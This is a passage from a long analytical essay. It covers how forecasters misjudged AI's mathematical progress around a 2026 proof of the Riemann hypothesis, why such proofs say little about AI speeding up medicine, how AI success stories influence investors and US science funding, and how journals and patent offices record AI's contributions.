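In October 2025 critics mocked OpenAI for presenting ten published solutions as new ones. Within about a year, AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture and OpenAI's agents had solved a Millennium Prize Problem. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20, 2026. That proof is the best test of forecasters because so many people had made predictions about it. The forecasts below come from Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*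 (2026).

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus, AI critic | September 2024 | Called it "misleading" for an OpenAI employee to suggest that AI might solve it |
| Metaculus, a forecasting website | July 2026 | A solution in the 2040s |
| Terence Tao, mathematician | About October 2026 | A solution around 2050 |
| Metaculus | Days before the proof | A solution in 2035 |
| Claude | About the time of the proof | A 0.05% chance within 40 days |

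These forecasts were all too pessimistic, but it would be unfair to blame them all on giving AI too little credit. By Gott's rule, a problem open since 1859 had about an even chance of lasting until the 2190s, so even a forecast of 2035 assumed a great deal of progress. Mowshowitz also points out that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date. Users probably expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

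Still, the public evidence was strong by then. On October 6, OpenAI had released hundreds of manuscripts, including one on a weaker version of the hypothesis. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) notes that AI had already shown that the zeta function's non-trivial zeros lie at most 3/8 from the critical line. The classical bound is 1/2, and under the hypothesis the distance is 0. The night before the announcement, someone asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away, and Aaronson replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

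These forecasts were about when the problem would be solved, so they were wrong however one divides the credit between Levent Alpöge and Claude. The division matters more for forecasts of what AI can do alone. In a note that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes guiding the pair to the right starting point, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

The mockery of October 2025 gave forecasters no good reason to become more pessimistic about AI capability, because no model had tried and failed to prove anything. Anyone who concluded from it that AI could not do original mathematics was treating an error in a post as evidence of what the model could do. Nobody has shown that the mockery did make forecasters more pessimistic.

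Accurate corrections can mislead in the same way. In August 2026, Howlett correctly reported in Scientific American (*No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*) that Claude had made progress on a related problem but had not proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof came 100 days later. Howlett had made no forecast, but a reader who inferred that AI would be unable to prove the hypothesis for a long time would have been badly wrong.

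Some people responded to the proof by arguing that the problem must have been easier than everyone thought. Häggström relays a reply from Nate Soares, who warns of the dangers of advanced AI. Soares accepts the point, but says that if the Riemann hypothesis was easier than expected, far more efficient AI algorithms may also be easier to find than people think.

Others overreacted. P versus NP, another Millennium Prize Problem, is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Mowshowitz reports that within a week, a prediction market's estimate of the chance that someone would settle it before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. That multiplies the odds by at least 19, slightly more than the increase made by the reader who forgot about the experts. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, but adds that 5% had been too low and that the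 market's odds for 2029 and later were still too low.

Bold forecasts outside mathematics have more often been too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five predictions by September. Only one came true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would write 90% of code by 2025. The website deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, which makes failures more likely, so its record doesn't show that forecasters in general are too optimistic.

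### From proofs to patients

Forecasters who underestimated AI in mathematics may overcorrect by expecting cures next. AI companies have improved their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This works best when a computer can check the answers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians checked the Riemann proof within a day.

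Suppose only one idea in a thousand works. A computer that checks one proof a minute can get through a thousand in less than 17 hours. A drug company would need years to take one molecule through human trials, and could never afford to test a thousand. The company also learns less from each failure, because a drug may fail due to the wrong target, dose or patients, whereas a proof checker shows which line is wrong.

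A famous proof should move a forecast about medicine only slightly. Suppose the proof had a 90% chance of appearing if AI will soon transform drug development, and a 70% chance if it won't. A reader who thought the transformation was 20% likely should raise that to about 24%.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei is much more optimistic in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He predicts that AI will compress the progress biologists would have made over "the next 50 to 100 years into five to 10 years", as quoted in Fortune. This could mean preventing nearly all infectious disease and greatly reducing deaths from cancer. The five to ten years begin only once AI is far more capable than it was in 2024.

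Amodei accepts that cells grow slowly and that trials take time, but he argues that a sufficiently capable AI would do the whole job of a biologist, including inventing better ways to measure and experiment, rather than just analyse data. He also argues that trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work, and gives the COVID-19 vaccines as an example of how quickly a very effective product can reach patients.

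The argument about trials is stronger than it may sound, because the number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of the effect's size. A drug that works twice as well needs only about a quarter as many patients. But a smaller trial is not always shorter. The melanoma trial of personalized vaccines had to follow patients for two years to see whose cancer returned, and a trial of a drug to prevent dementia might take ten, however well the drug works.

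Long clinical trials make it hard for AI to speed up medicine tenfold, fitting a century of progress into a decade. A drug that needs eight years of trials, as rentosertib will have had by the time its phase 3 results arrive, must start them in the first two years to finish within the decade. AI might put a hundred such drugs into trials at once, which would be an enormous benefit. But researchers would learn from those trials only near the end of the decade, too late for a second round, whereas a century of ordinary progress would include many rounds.

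Other people who work on AI for science identify the same obstacle. State of AI Report calls access to experiments the bottleneck in biology, chemistry and materials science. Jonah Cool of Anthropic told Fortune that the essay had been an inspiration, but he described a more modest use for AI. In his example, a scientist who wants to run 100 experiments but can pay for only ten asks AI which ones to run. Better choices could give the laboratory several times as many discoveries for the same money, although each experiment would take just as long.

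Amodei may turn out to be right, but mathematical proofs can't show that he is. Better evidence would be AI-designed drugs succeeding in phase 2 trials more often than other drugs against the same targets, or a fall in development times. Neither had clearly happened by late 2026.

AI could also contribute to medicine indirectly, by first improving AI itself. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which unfortunately includes building better AI. Häggström agrees that proving theorems and building AI take similar abilities, and thinks AI may be able to start improving itself within months.

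This argument is more convincing than one that goes directly from proofs to cures, because a new training method can be tested in hours or days. But much of AI research is deciding what to try, which is harder to check. In Epoch AI's test, the better of two models achieved only 15% of a human method's gain. Even a much more capable AI would have to wait for patients in a trial to get better or worse.

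### What time horizons add

Success stories leave out the failures and often the human help. A measured series can include both, by giving AI models the same set of tasks and counting every attempt. The best-known series comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then has each model attempt the tasks alone and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

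p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is h, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It is a measure of difficulty, not of how long the model can keep working, since models usually finish much faster than people.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

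Forecasts based on this series have done better than those about the Riemann hypothesis. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By March one model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the prediction much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. November's 27 hours is close to the original prediction. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Cotra may have given up on the forecast too early.

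The time horizon estimates are imprecise. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. The trend in horizons is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that different assumptions about how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although a consistent error in those times could more than double or halve the horizons.

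A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A model is also expected to fail half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, which matters to anyone planning to rely on it. If b is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon will succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under 7 hours, and 98% of the time only on tasks of about 33 minutes. The 33-minute figure is illustrative, because METR says it has far too few tasks to measure such high reliability.

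Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found them similar in mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration on other tests but warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check. METR's tasks also tend to have clearer goals and need less background knowledge than most real work.

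*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) tries to measure the effect of this tidiness by comparing horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own employees' use of AI. For the same models, the benchmark horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam had to estimate the benchmark horizons from another index, so the exact ratios are doubtful, and employees may give AI some tasks that nobody could complete. But OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

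METR has begun to test judgment directly. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models' designs as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so AI seems to be improving here too. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

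Even with a perfect data series, forecasters would still have to choose how to extend it. METR cites a model of AI progress in which changing one assumption, how quickly the doublings speed up, moves the predicted arrival of an AI that can fully automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

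## How success stories reach investors and governments

Investors and officials have to decide how much to spend before forecasters agree on what AI will be able to do in 2028 or 2050, and success stories may influence their decisions. But a minister who mentions AlphaFold in a speech about research funding may have found the example after making the decision, and funding can increase after a discovery for unrelated reasons. Showing that a story changed a decision requires evidence of what the investor or minister would have done without it.

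### A story that moved a share price

The clearest evidence comes from a cancer treatment unrelated to AI. On Sunday, May 3, 1998, The New York Times ran a front-page story about drugs that had eliminated tumours in mice. Shares in EntreMed, which held rights to the drugs, had closed at about $12 on Friday, but opened at $85 on Monday and closed that day near $52. In *Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer* (2001), Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev point out that Nature and several newspapers, including the Times, had reported the research more than five months earlier. The science was already public, so the jump must have come from the prominence of the story.

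Usually the result and the story arrive together. Economists then use an event study, which compares a share's return with what the market's movement would predict:

abnormal return = R − (α + βRₘ),

where R is the share's return, Rₘ is the market's, and α and β describe how the share normally moves with the market. If α is 0 and β is 1.5, a share that rises 12% on a day when the market rises 2% has an abnormal return of 9%. This can't separate a good trial result from the AI label attached to it. For that, researchers would have to compare the result with similar ones from companies that don't mention AI.

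Labels can affect how investors value a company. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied companies that adopted internet-style names in 1998 and 1999. Their shares earned abnormal returns of about 74% over the ten days around the announcement, regardless of how much business the companies did online. The label "AI-discovered" could have a similar effect, though the dot-com bubble is a poor guide to how large it would be.

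### AI drug companies

In July 2023 the chipmaker Nvidia invested $50 million in Recursion, a company that uses AI to look for drugs, and Recursion's shares rose by about 78% in a day. Neither company had announced a discovery. Investors were probably responding to Nvidia's endorsement, so the jump doesn't show how they respond to success stories.

Paul Conyngham founded the company Gamgee after his dog Rosie's treatment, and its press release about raising $4 million included her story. The company would hardly exist without Rosie, so her story probably changed where that money went, although the human melanoma trials may also have encouraged the investors.

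When drugs fail in trials, investors eventually go back to judging companies by the evidence. Recursion dropped its drug for a condition of the brain's blood vessels in May 2025 and cut about a fifth of its staff the next month. BenevolentAI listed in Amsterdam in 2022, valued at up to €1.5 billion, but its eczema drug failed and it left the exchange in 2025. The company also deserved a lot of credit for suggesting baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19, but it earned little from the discovery because Eli Lilly owned the drug.

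Companies are more cautious in regulatory filings than in publicity. Recursion, for example, warns in its annual reports that its approach may not lead to successful drugs. US law gives companies some protection from lawsuits over optimistic forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, so the warning doesn't mean that Recursion privately doubts its AI.

American authorities have acted against false claims about AI, but the best-known cases don't involve scientific discoveries. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had misled clients about their use of AI. In 2025 prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by passing off the work of people overseas as automation. Records can show whether a company used AI at all, but prosecuting a company for calling a drug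 "AI-discovered" would be much harder, because the term is loose and nearly every drug company uses some software that could justify it.

### Cancer vaccines at the White House

At the White House on January 21, 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank presented Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said that AI could help detect a person's cancer from a blood test and design a vaccine against it, and that robots could make the vaccine in about 48 hours.

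Ellison was describing a hope. The first melanoma trial of a personalized mRNA vaccine gave it some basis, though that vaccine took weeks to make. His remark can't have caused the investment, because the companies had already made the plan they came to announce.

It did not protect government funding for mRNA either. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects, mainly against respiratory viruses, worth almost $500 million. The department said that other uses of mRNA were unaffected.

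### The Genesis Mission

The US government's main programme for AI in science began on November 24, 2025, with the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). The order requires the Department of Energy to connect federal supercomputers, datasets and laboratories into one platform and to list at least 20 scientific challenges for it. It compares the effort to the Manhattan Project but mentions no discovery made with AI.

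In July 2026 the U.S. government announced more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission from over 15 agencies. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists goals such as finding the causes of chronic disease, but no past AI discovery. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, testified to Congress the same day. In his written statement, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), he writes that a main motivation for promoting American AI is "the belief" that it can rapidly accelerate science. AlphaFold and other successes probably contributed to that belief, but the statement names none of them.

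The mission's main goal is also vague. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes it as doubling scientific productivity within a decade, and the White House announcement describes it as doubling "R&D output". These are different goals, because a country that doubles both its research staff and its results doubles its output but not its productivity. The order contains neither target. It requires yearly reports on "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies", but no comparison with research done without the programme.

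According to E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*, the government chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. Officials could compare the results of the lowest-ranked winners with those of the applicants who narrowly missed out. This would measure the effect of the funding more than that of AI, since many rejected applicants will also use AI, but it would be much better than counting the winners' publications.

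### The successes in the White House report

In a report published the day before the $5 billion announcement, Kratsios (2026, *Science*) calls the early returns from AI "striking" and supports this with a list of research papers. A later section adds an example from mathematics.

| What Kratsios credits to AI | Whether it is accurate |
|---|---|
| Predicting protein structures with atomic accuracy | Yes, for many proteins (AlphaFold) |
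| Designing new proteins | Yes (a program called RFdiffusion) |
| Modelling how molecules move "for drug discovery" | Partly; the cited paper is about simulating proteins and does not report a new drug |
| Better control of plasma in fusion research | Yes, in an experimental reactor |
| Uncovering phenomena in particle data that people would have missed | No; the search found nothing new |
| Finishing a computer-checked proof of the prime number theorem in three weeks | Yes, but Kratsios leaves out the human help |

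The particle physics claim is wrong. Its source is *Search for new phenomena in two-body invariant mass distributions* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2023), a study of proton collisions at CERN, the European physics laboratory. The physicists trained a neural network to compress 1,287 numbers describing each collision into 200 and then reconstruct the originals. A network that has learned mostly from ordinary collisions will reconstruct unusual ones badly, so the physicists could use large errors to pick out events for a closer look. They started with about 166 million events and searched the unusual ones for signs of new particles. They found "no significant deviations" from the predictions of known physics.

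The network was still useful because, in simulations, it made most of the hypothetical particles easier to detect, so the physicists could rule out some possibilities with more confidence. The same report says science should value good negative results more, and Kratsios could have cited this study as an example.

The prime number theorem describes how often prime numbers occur, and mathematicians first proved it in 1896. Kratsios recounts that more than 20 people spent 18 months translating a proof into a form that a computer could check and got stuck, and that a startup using AI then finished in three weeks. The startup, Math Inc, says that its AI agent produced most of the statements and proofs "with targeted human scaffolding and review". The agent deserves most of the credit for the formal text, but a reader of Kratsios's account would not know that experts had guided it. The three weeks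 also exclude the time others had already spent on much of the groundwork.

These successes are unlikely to have caused the $5 billion commitment, because the mission was already eight months old and the agencies must have arranged their contributions before the report appeared. The report has influenced other funding. The National Science Foundation (NSF) says that new calls for proposals "deliver on a central premise" of the report, that America must respond to the forces reshaping science and make exceptional work more common. The NSF is responding by matching grants to different kinds of research, with some long and some short. The case for this approach does not depend on whether AI has made any discoveries.

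### Where the money comes from

Success stories could do harm if they led governments to move money from experiments to computation. There is good evidence that money is moving towards AI. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the $5 billion commitment draws on the NSF, NASA and other agencies, while overall federal research funding is due to fall in 2027. The Defense Department expects to contribute more than $1.5 billion over two years, according to the American Institute of Physics.

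The NSF, which funds much of the country's basic research, could lose the most. AIP's *FYI* reports that the government wants to cut the agency's budget by 54% in 2027, to $4 billion. The NSF would then make 2,900 competitive awards, down from 7,400 in 2025. Congress rejected a similar cut the year before, so this one may not happen either.

Some of the shift may already have begun. Nature's *NSF set to issue lowest number of new grants in four decades* (2026) reported in August that the NSF was withholding $1 billion for a special White House project. UIDP's *Industry-Integrated PhD (I-PhD) Scholars Program* describes a congressional hearing at which members cited a Nature article that put the amount going to White House initiatives such as Genesis at about $1.5 billion. Kratsios referred questions about the allocation to the NSF. Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, disputes reports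 that his office is diverting research funds, according to Zhang.

Even if funding did shift towards AI, success stories may not be the reason. In Eos, van Deelen links cuts to the NSF's basic science programmes to the expansion of X-Labs, independent research teams that do not have to work on AI. The government also wants to reduce research spending for other reasons. Tech Policy Press reports early signs that the wider cuts are slowing progress in AI for science too.

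It is less clear that Genesis favours computation over experiments. APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026) reports that money in the 2027 request would go to supercomputers at two national laboratories. But one of the mission's 18 announced challenges is to build autonomous laboratories, and at least four others include automated experiments or testing. The White House has not published how much of the $5 billion goes to computation and how much to experiments.

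Industry's contributions are more clearly weighted towards computing. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reports that companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits by October. A laboratory can't use computing credits to buy chemicals or pay a technician. The contributions may also cost the companies less than their stated value, if that value is based on the prices charged to paying customers.

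### Paying to test AI's ideas

In July 2026 Google DeepMind argued in *Conjecture Machines* that testing is becoming the main obstacle to AI-assisted science, because AI agents can produce many hypotheses at little cost while most laboratory tests remain slow and expensive. The company asked governments to invest in existing laboratories, build automated ones and open both to more researchers.

This might be money well spent. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 ideas a year and 5% of them work, so it makes five discoveries. An AI that supplies ten times as many ideas of the same quality adds no discoveries, because the laboratory can still test only 100. If the AI picks better ideas and raises the hit rate to 10%, the laboratory makes ten discoveries. Doubling the laboratory's capacity would then add ten more, compared with five without the AI. Good AI therefore makes laboratories more valuable,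 as long as the AI doesn't run out of good ideas.

Google has an interest in this argument because it sells AI, and a scientist who can test more ideas has more use for a system that proposes them. The paper first asks for wider access to AI agents, and suggests that governments may need larger budgets or new programmes to provide it. According to AIP, Google had also pledged $40 million in AI use and cloud credits to Genesis, which could introduce many scientists to its products.

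The company's two main examples make its AI look better than it should. José Penadés's team had published half of the answer to the phage-tail question in 2023, but the paper describes the answer as "known only inside" his laboratory. Experts had selected the AI's three liver fibrosis targets from its top-ranked ideas, but the paper presents the test as a contest between three drugs that the AI picked and two that Gary Peltz picked.

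The case for more testing doesn't depend on these examples, and parts of the paper go against Google's interest. A leader of Google's Co-Scientist project admits that a single invented claim "on page 10 of an output can invalidate the whole thing". The paper also warns governments not to treat AI as a reason to spend less on science. But it doesn't measure how many promising AI ideas are waiting to be tested, so how much money the problem needs is still debatable.

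The White House report warns that false findings will multiply as AI makes plausible results easier to produce than to check, and calls for a "verifier" as powerful as the "generator" that Genesis is building. It says that submissions to leading AI conferences have risen by as much as 60% in a year, and that the National Institutes of Health has begun an initiative to repeat important studies. The amount of funding for remotely controlled laboratories is uncertain. Kratsios puts the NSF's initial investment at $380 million, while Google DeepMind gives $100 million for what seems to be the same network.

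More robots won't necessarily mean better checking. Kratsios praises several automated laboratories, including the A-Lab in Berkeley, whose developers reported in 2023 that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. The following year Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new. Kratsios sensibly doesn't repeat the original claim. The dispute suggests that some of the money for automated laboratories should pay for independent experts to check their results.

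### Patients and sceptical officials

Stories about AI cures could harm patients by leading them to trust chatbots too much. There is some evidence that people already trust AI medical advice too much. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shruthi Shekar and colleagues asked 300 people to judge medical answers from doctors and from an AI. The participants trusted even the AI's inaccurate answers about as much as the doctors', and many said they would follow the advice. The study did not test whether success stories increase that trust, but researchers could do so by showing Rosie's story to a random half of the participants before they rate the answers.

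Officials can also underestimate what AI has done. In the July 2026 report, Kratsios describes AI as capable of "solving mathematics problems at a graduate level", two months after OpenAI's model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture. He adds that AI has begun to prove new theorems, but gives no example. A government that took "graduate level" literally would plan to use AI as a mathematical assistant, when it was already producing results that experts had failed to find. The understatement probably did little harm here, since Kratsios wanted to spend billions on AI anyway. It could matter more in a country where officials are still deciding whether their scientists need access to the best models.

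## Formal rules for recording who did what

Officials and investors could judge success stories more easily if each one came with a record of who did what. Journals and patent offices have required such records since long before AI. Journals want somebody to answer for a paper, and patent offices want to know who has the first right to an invention. Neither purpose needs an accurate account of what a machine contributed.

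### Authors have to answer for the work

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets authorship rules that many medical journals follow. An author must have contributed substantially to the work, helped to write or revise it, approved the final version and agreed to be accountable for it. An AI might meet the first two conditions, but it can't be accountable. In January, ICMJE (2026) added a separate section on AI that bars AI tools from the byline and requires authors to disclose any use of them when submitting a paper.

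Mathematicians have similar rules. The London Mathematical Society's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a policy for its journals, bars AI authors for the same reason. Authors must name any AI tool and describe how they used it, whether for ideas, calculations, proofs or better English. The European Mathematical Society's *Code of Practice for Mathematical Publication* (2025) makes authors responsible for finding out whether their results are new and for correcting missing attributions promptly. These duties would cover omissions like the one the Yang–Mills committee found.

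In June, Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. They ask mathematicians to include a section in each paper on the tools and computing resources they used. They also ask them to search actively for the sources behind an AI's ideas, and to say so when they can't find them. They go further than the journals on authorship, writing that credit as well as responsibility "should not be given to automated systems".

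The rule about responsibility is sensible, but the rule about credit can leave a gap in the record. Gowers pointed this out soon after the declaration appeared, in a comment that Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes in its November 24 instalment on authorship. OpenAI's model used difficult human mathematics to disprove the unit distance conjecture, but nobody has credited the solution to a human, and Gowers thinks nobody should. If the model can't have the credit either, the record doesn't show who took the decisive step. The declaration's defenders can fairly reply that AI draws on a great deal of human labour, which is a good reason to cite the people whose work the model used, but none of those people combined that work into the disproof.

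David Holmes, who co-wrote the declaration, told Quanta that authorship has always combined having the idea, writing the text, taking responsibility for it, being able to answer questions about it and expecting others to judge the author's ability by it. An AI can do some of these, so a record that lists them separately would be more accurate than a byline.

AI companies' bylines don't solve the problem of recording who did what. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI has signed its mathematical results "OpenAI" since May, without naming any human authors. A spokesperson said this was because everyone at the company contributed. Anthropic lists Claude as the author, while Google DeepMind still names its researchers. Anthropic's practice also varies by field, since the technical report on ART has human authors.

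### Inventors have to be human

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, tested patent law by naming his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor of a food container and an emergency light. In 2022 a US appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Vidal* that only a natural person can be an inventor. The UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion about British law in December 2023 and added that owning the machine did not entitle Thaler to the patents. Neither court decided whether people can patent what they invent with AI's help, because Thaler maintained that DABUS had invented the products by itself.

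The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) first addressed inventorship of AI-assisted inventions in February 2024. Squire Patton Boggs' *New Inventorship Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) explains that the office applied a test for joint inventors, which required a person to contribute significantly to the invention and do more than explain what was already known.

The USPTO's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025) replaced the office's earlier guidance in November, and the office now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. Inventorship depends mainly on conception, meaning whether a person formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. The office presumes that the people named in an application are the real inventors. Foley Hoag's *USPTO Issues Superseding Guidance On Inventorship For AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) predicts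 that the change will probably make human inventorship easier to establish.

Courts don't have to follow the guidance, however. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, relays a warning from the law firm Nixon Peabody that companies accused of infringing a patent may argue that no human conceived the invention. To conceive an invention, a person must think of a way to get the result, not just want it. A researcher who gives an AI genetic data on particular cancer patients and tells it to find genes that meet set conditions has good evidence of conception, but one who asks it for any possible treatment in all the cancer data would need to show creative selection or testing afterwards. A patent usually protects several versions or parts of an invention, and if no human conceived one of them, a court might invalidate the whole patent.

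This is awkward for companies that advertise their AI. Insilico's press release promotes rentosertib as "Generative AI-Driven", but any US patent on the molecule must name people as inventors. Both descriptions could be accurate, because chemists also worked on the molecule. But a competitor challenging such a patent could quote the press release, and Insilico might then have to show what each chemist conceived.

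In *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, Atamewan (2026) argues that investors should price this uncertainty into an invention. If a patent would be worth $100 million but has a 10% chance of failing because no human conceived the invention, a buyer should pay about $90 million. Companies therefore have a financial reason to keep good records, but mostly of what people did. According to 商傳媒, Nixon Peabody advises them to keep prompts that show the AI merely carried out human instructions. Files that lawyers assemble for this purpose will tend to give the AI too little credit, unlike press releases, which tend to give it too much.

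### Records that separate the contributions

Many journals ask for a contributor statement based on CRediT, a standard list of 14 roles such as conceptualization, software and writing the first draft. CRediT is meant for people, and it doesn't record how much direction each person was given. If journals extended it to AI, they could list both the coding agent in *Physics Is All You Need?* and the agents that found ART under "software" and "investigation". But the coding agent made almost none of the important judgments, while the agents that found ART noticed the repeats, a difference that an autonomy profile would show.

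*From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) describes AI's part in four stages of a mathematical project, from formulating the question to explaining the result, and deliberately assigns no credit. It keeps the stages separate because what happened in one reveals little about what happened in another. For example, people may thoroughly check a proof that an AI found almost alone, and a paper that a person wrote may contain steps that nobody has checked.

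The best-known public record of AI's work in mathematics is the list of AI contributions to Erdős problems, which Terence Tao started and other mathematicians help to maintain. It separates solutions that an AI produced largely alone from joint work with people, literature searches and translations into Lean. These categories matter when counting successes. In early 2026 Scientific American reported that AI had helped to move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October, mostly by finding old papers, so crediting AI with solving all of them would have been badly wrong.

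The list also includes a warning against using it as a scoreboard. Some Erdős problems are famous and extremely hard, while others had barely been attempted. A solution may exploit a loophole in the wording that Erdős did not intend. People seldom report an AI's failures, so the list can't show how often AIs succeed.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reduces that last difficulty by fixing the set of problems in advance. All 68 were open when Epoch AI created the benchmark in August, and 17 have since been solved, including any that people solved without AI. For its own successful attempts, Epoch AI gives the model, the date and, where available, the Lean proof and the full transcript, including the code the model ran. No model it has tested had a published data cutoff later than June, so none could have learned a solution that appeared after August. An older solution that everyone had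 overlooked could still be in the training data.

First Proof, an independent project, tests AI systems on research problems contributed by mathematicians who have solved them but never posted them online. In the second batch, experts judged that seven of the ten problems had received an essentially sound answer from at least one of four AI systems. The computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. The failures are public too, so readers can tell how often AI succeeded.

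### Less credit for being first

Tao (2026) thinks better records alone won't be enough, because mathematicians also reward the wrong part of the work. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, he writes that somebody who solved a hard problem usually also used to develop new techniques, train students and come to understand the subject better. Proofs were scarce, so counting them was a reasonable way to measure all of this. AI can now produce a proof without any of these other benefits, which makes the count misleading.

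Tao describes five stages in the development of a proof: producing it, verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. The first two are getting much faster, so finished proofs will accumulate faster than mathematicians can take them through the later stages. Tao therefore wants mathematicians to get less credit for proving a result first and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining, refereeing and finding the right proof to replace the first one.

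A human author often slows down or apologizes at the hardest step, and Tao finds these signs useful because they show readers where to concentrate. Polished AI writing may lack them and present routine and difficult steps with the same ease.

Events in the weeks after the Riemann announcement support Tao's view that this work deserves more credit. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof from 17 million lines to about 300,000. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University published a 73-page account, mostly drafted by Claude, that identifies the steps still taken on trust. About ninety volunteers and their coding agents translated into Lean a rival 940-page proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had not used AI. They found 293 false statements and showed that the argument depended on a step equivalent to the Riemann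 hypothesis. Hardly any of these people would have received much credit under the old system.

Less emphasis on being first might also have prevented some of the trouble in September, when Buckmaster and Alpöge rushed out their Euler paper.

Tao's rule for publication is more debatable. He thinks authors should not publish a result, even one with a computer-verified proof, unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it with proper attribution. This seems right for journals, whose referees need somebody to question. But if Alpöge had kept the Riemann proof private until he could explain all of it, nobody else could have shortened or explained it. Hexagon, a new server for mathematical preprints, has a more flexible rule. According to Quanta Magazine, a person must take responsibility for each paper, often under the label "Contributed by", and disclose how much of the text an AI wrote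 and how much they understand.

Tao also regards a proof that no human can explain as incomplete. That is reasonable as a statement about mathematicians' goals, but it would be misleading as a measure of AI, because the Riemann hypothesis was settled in November whether or not anyone could explain the proof.

### What a checkable claim should contain

A reader seems to need at least seven pieces of information to check an attribution claim. The table applies them to Google's October 2025 announcement about C2S-Scale, the model that suggested silmitasertib to make tumours more visible to the immune system.

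| Item | What Google's announcement gave | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact result | The drug and a little interferon raised antigen presentation by roughly 50% | What the 50% was measured against |
| Search for prior work | Nobody had reported this effect of the drug | Where the researchers had looked |
| Data cutoff | The test cells were absent from the training data | Which papers the model had trained on |
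| Human interventions | People designed the screen and chose the pattern to look for | Who picked the drugs to test, and how |
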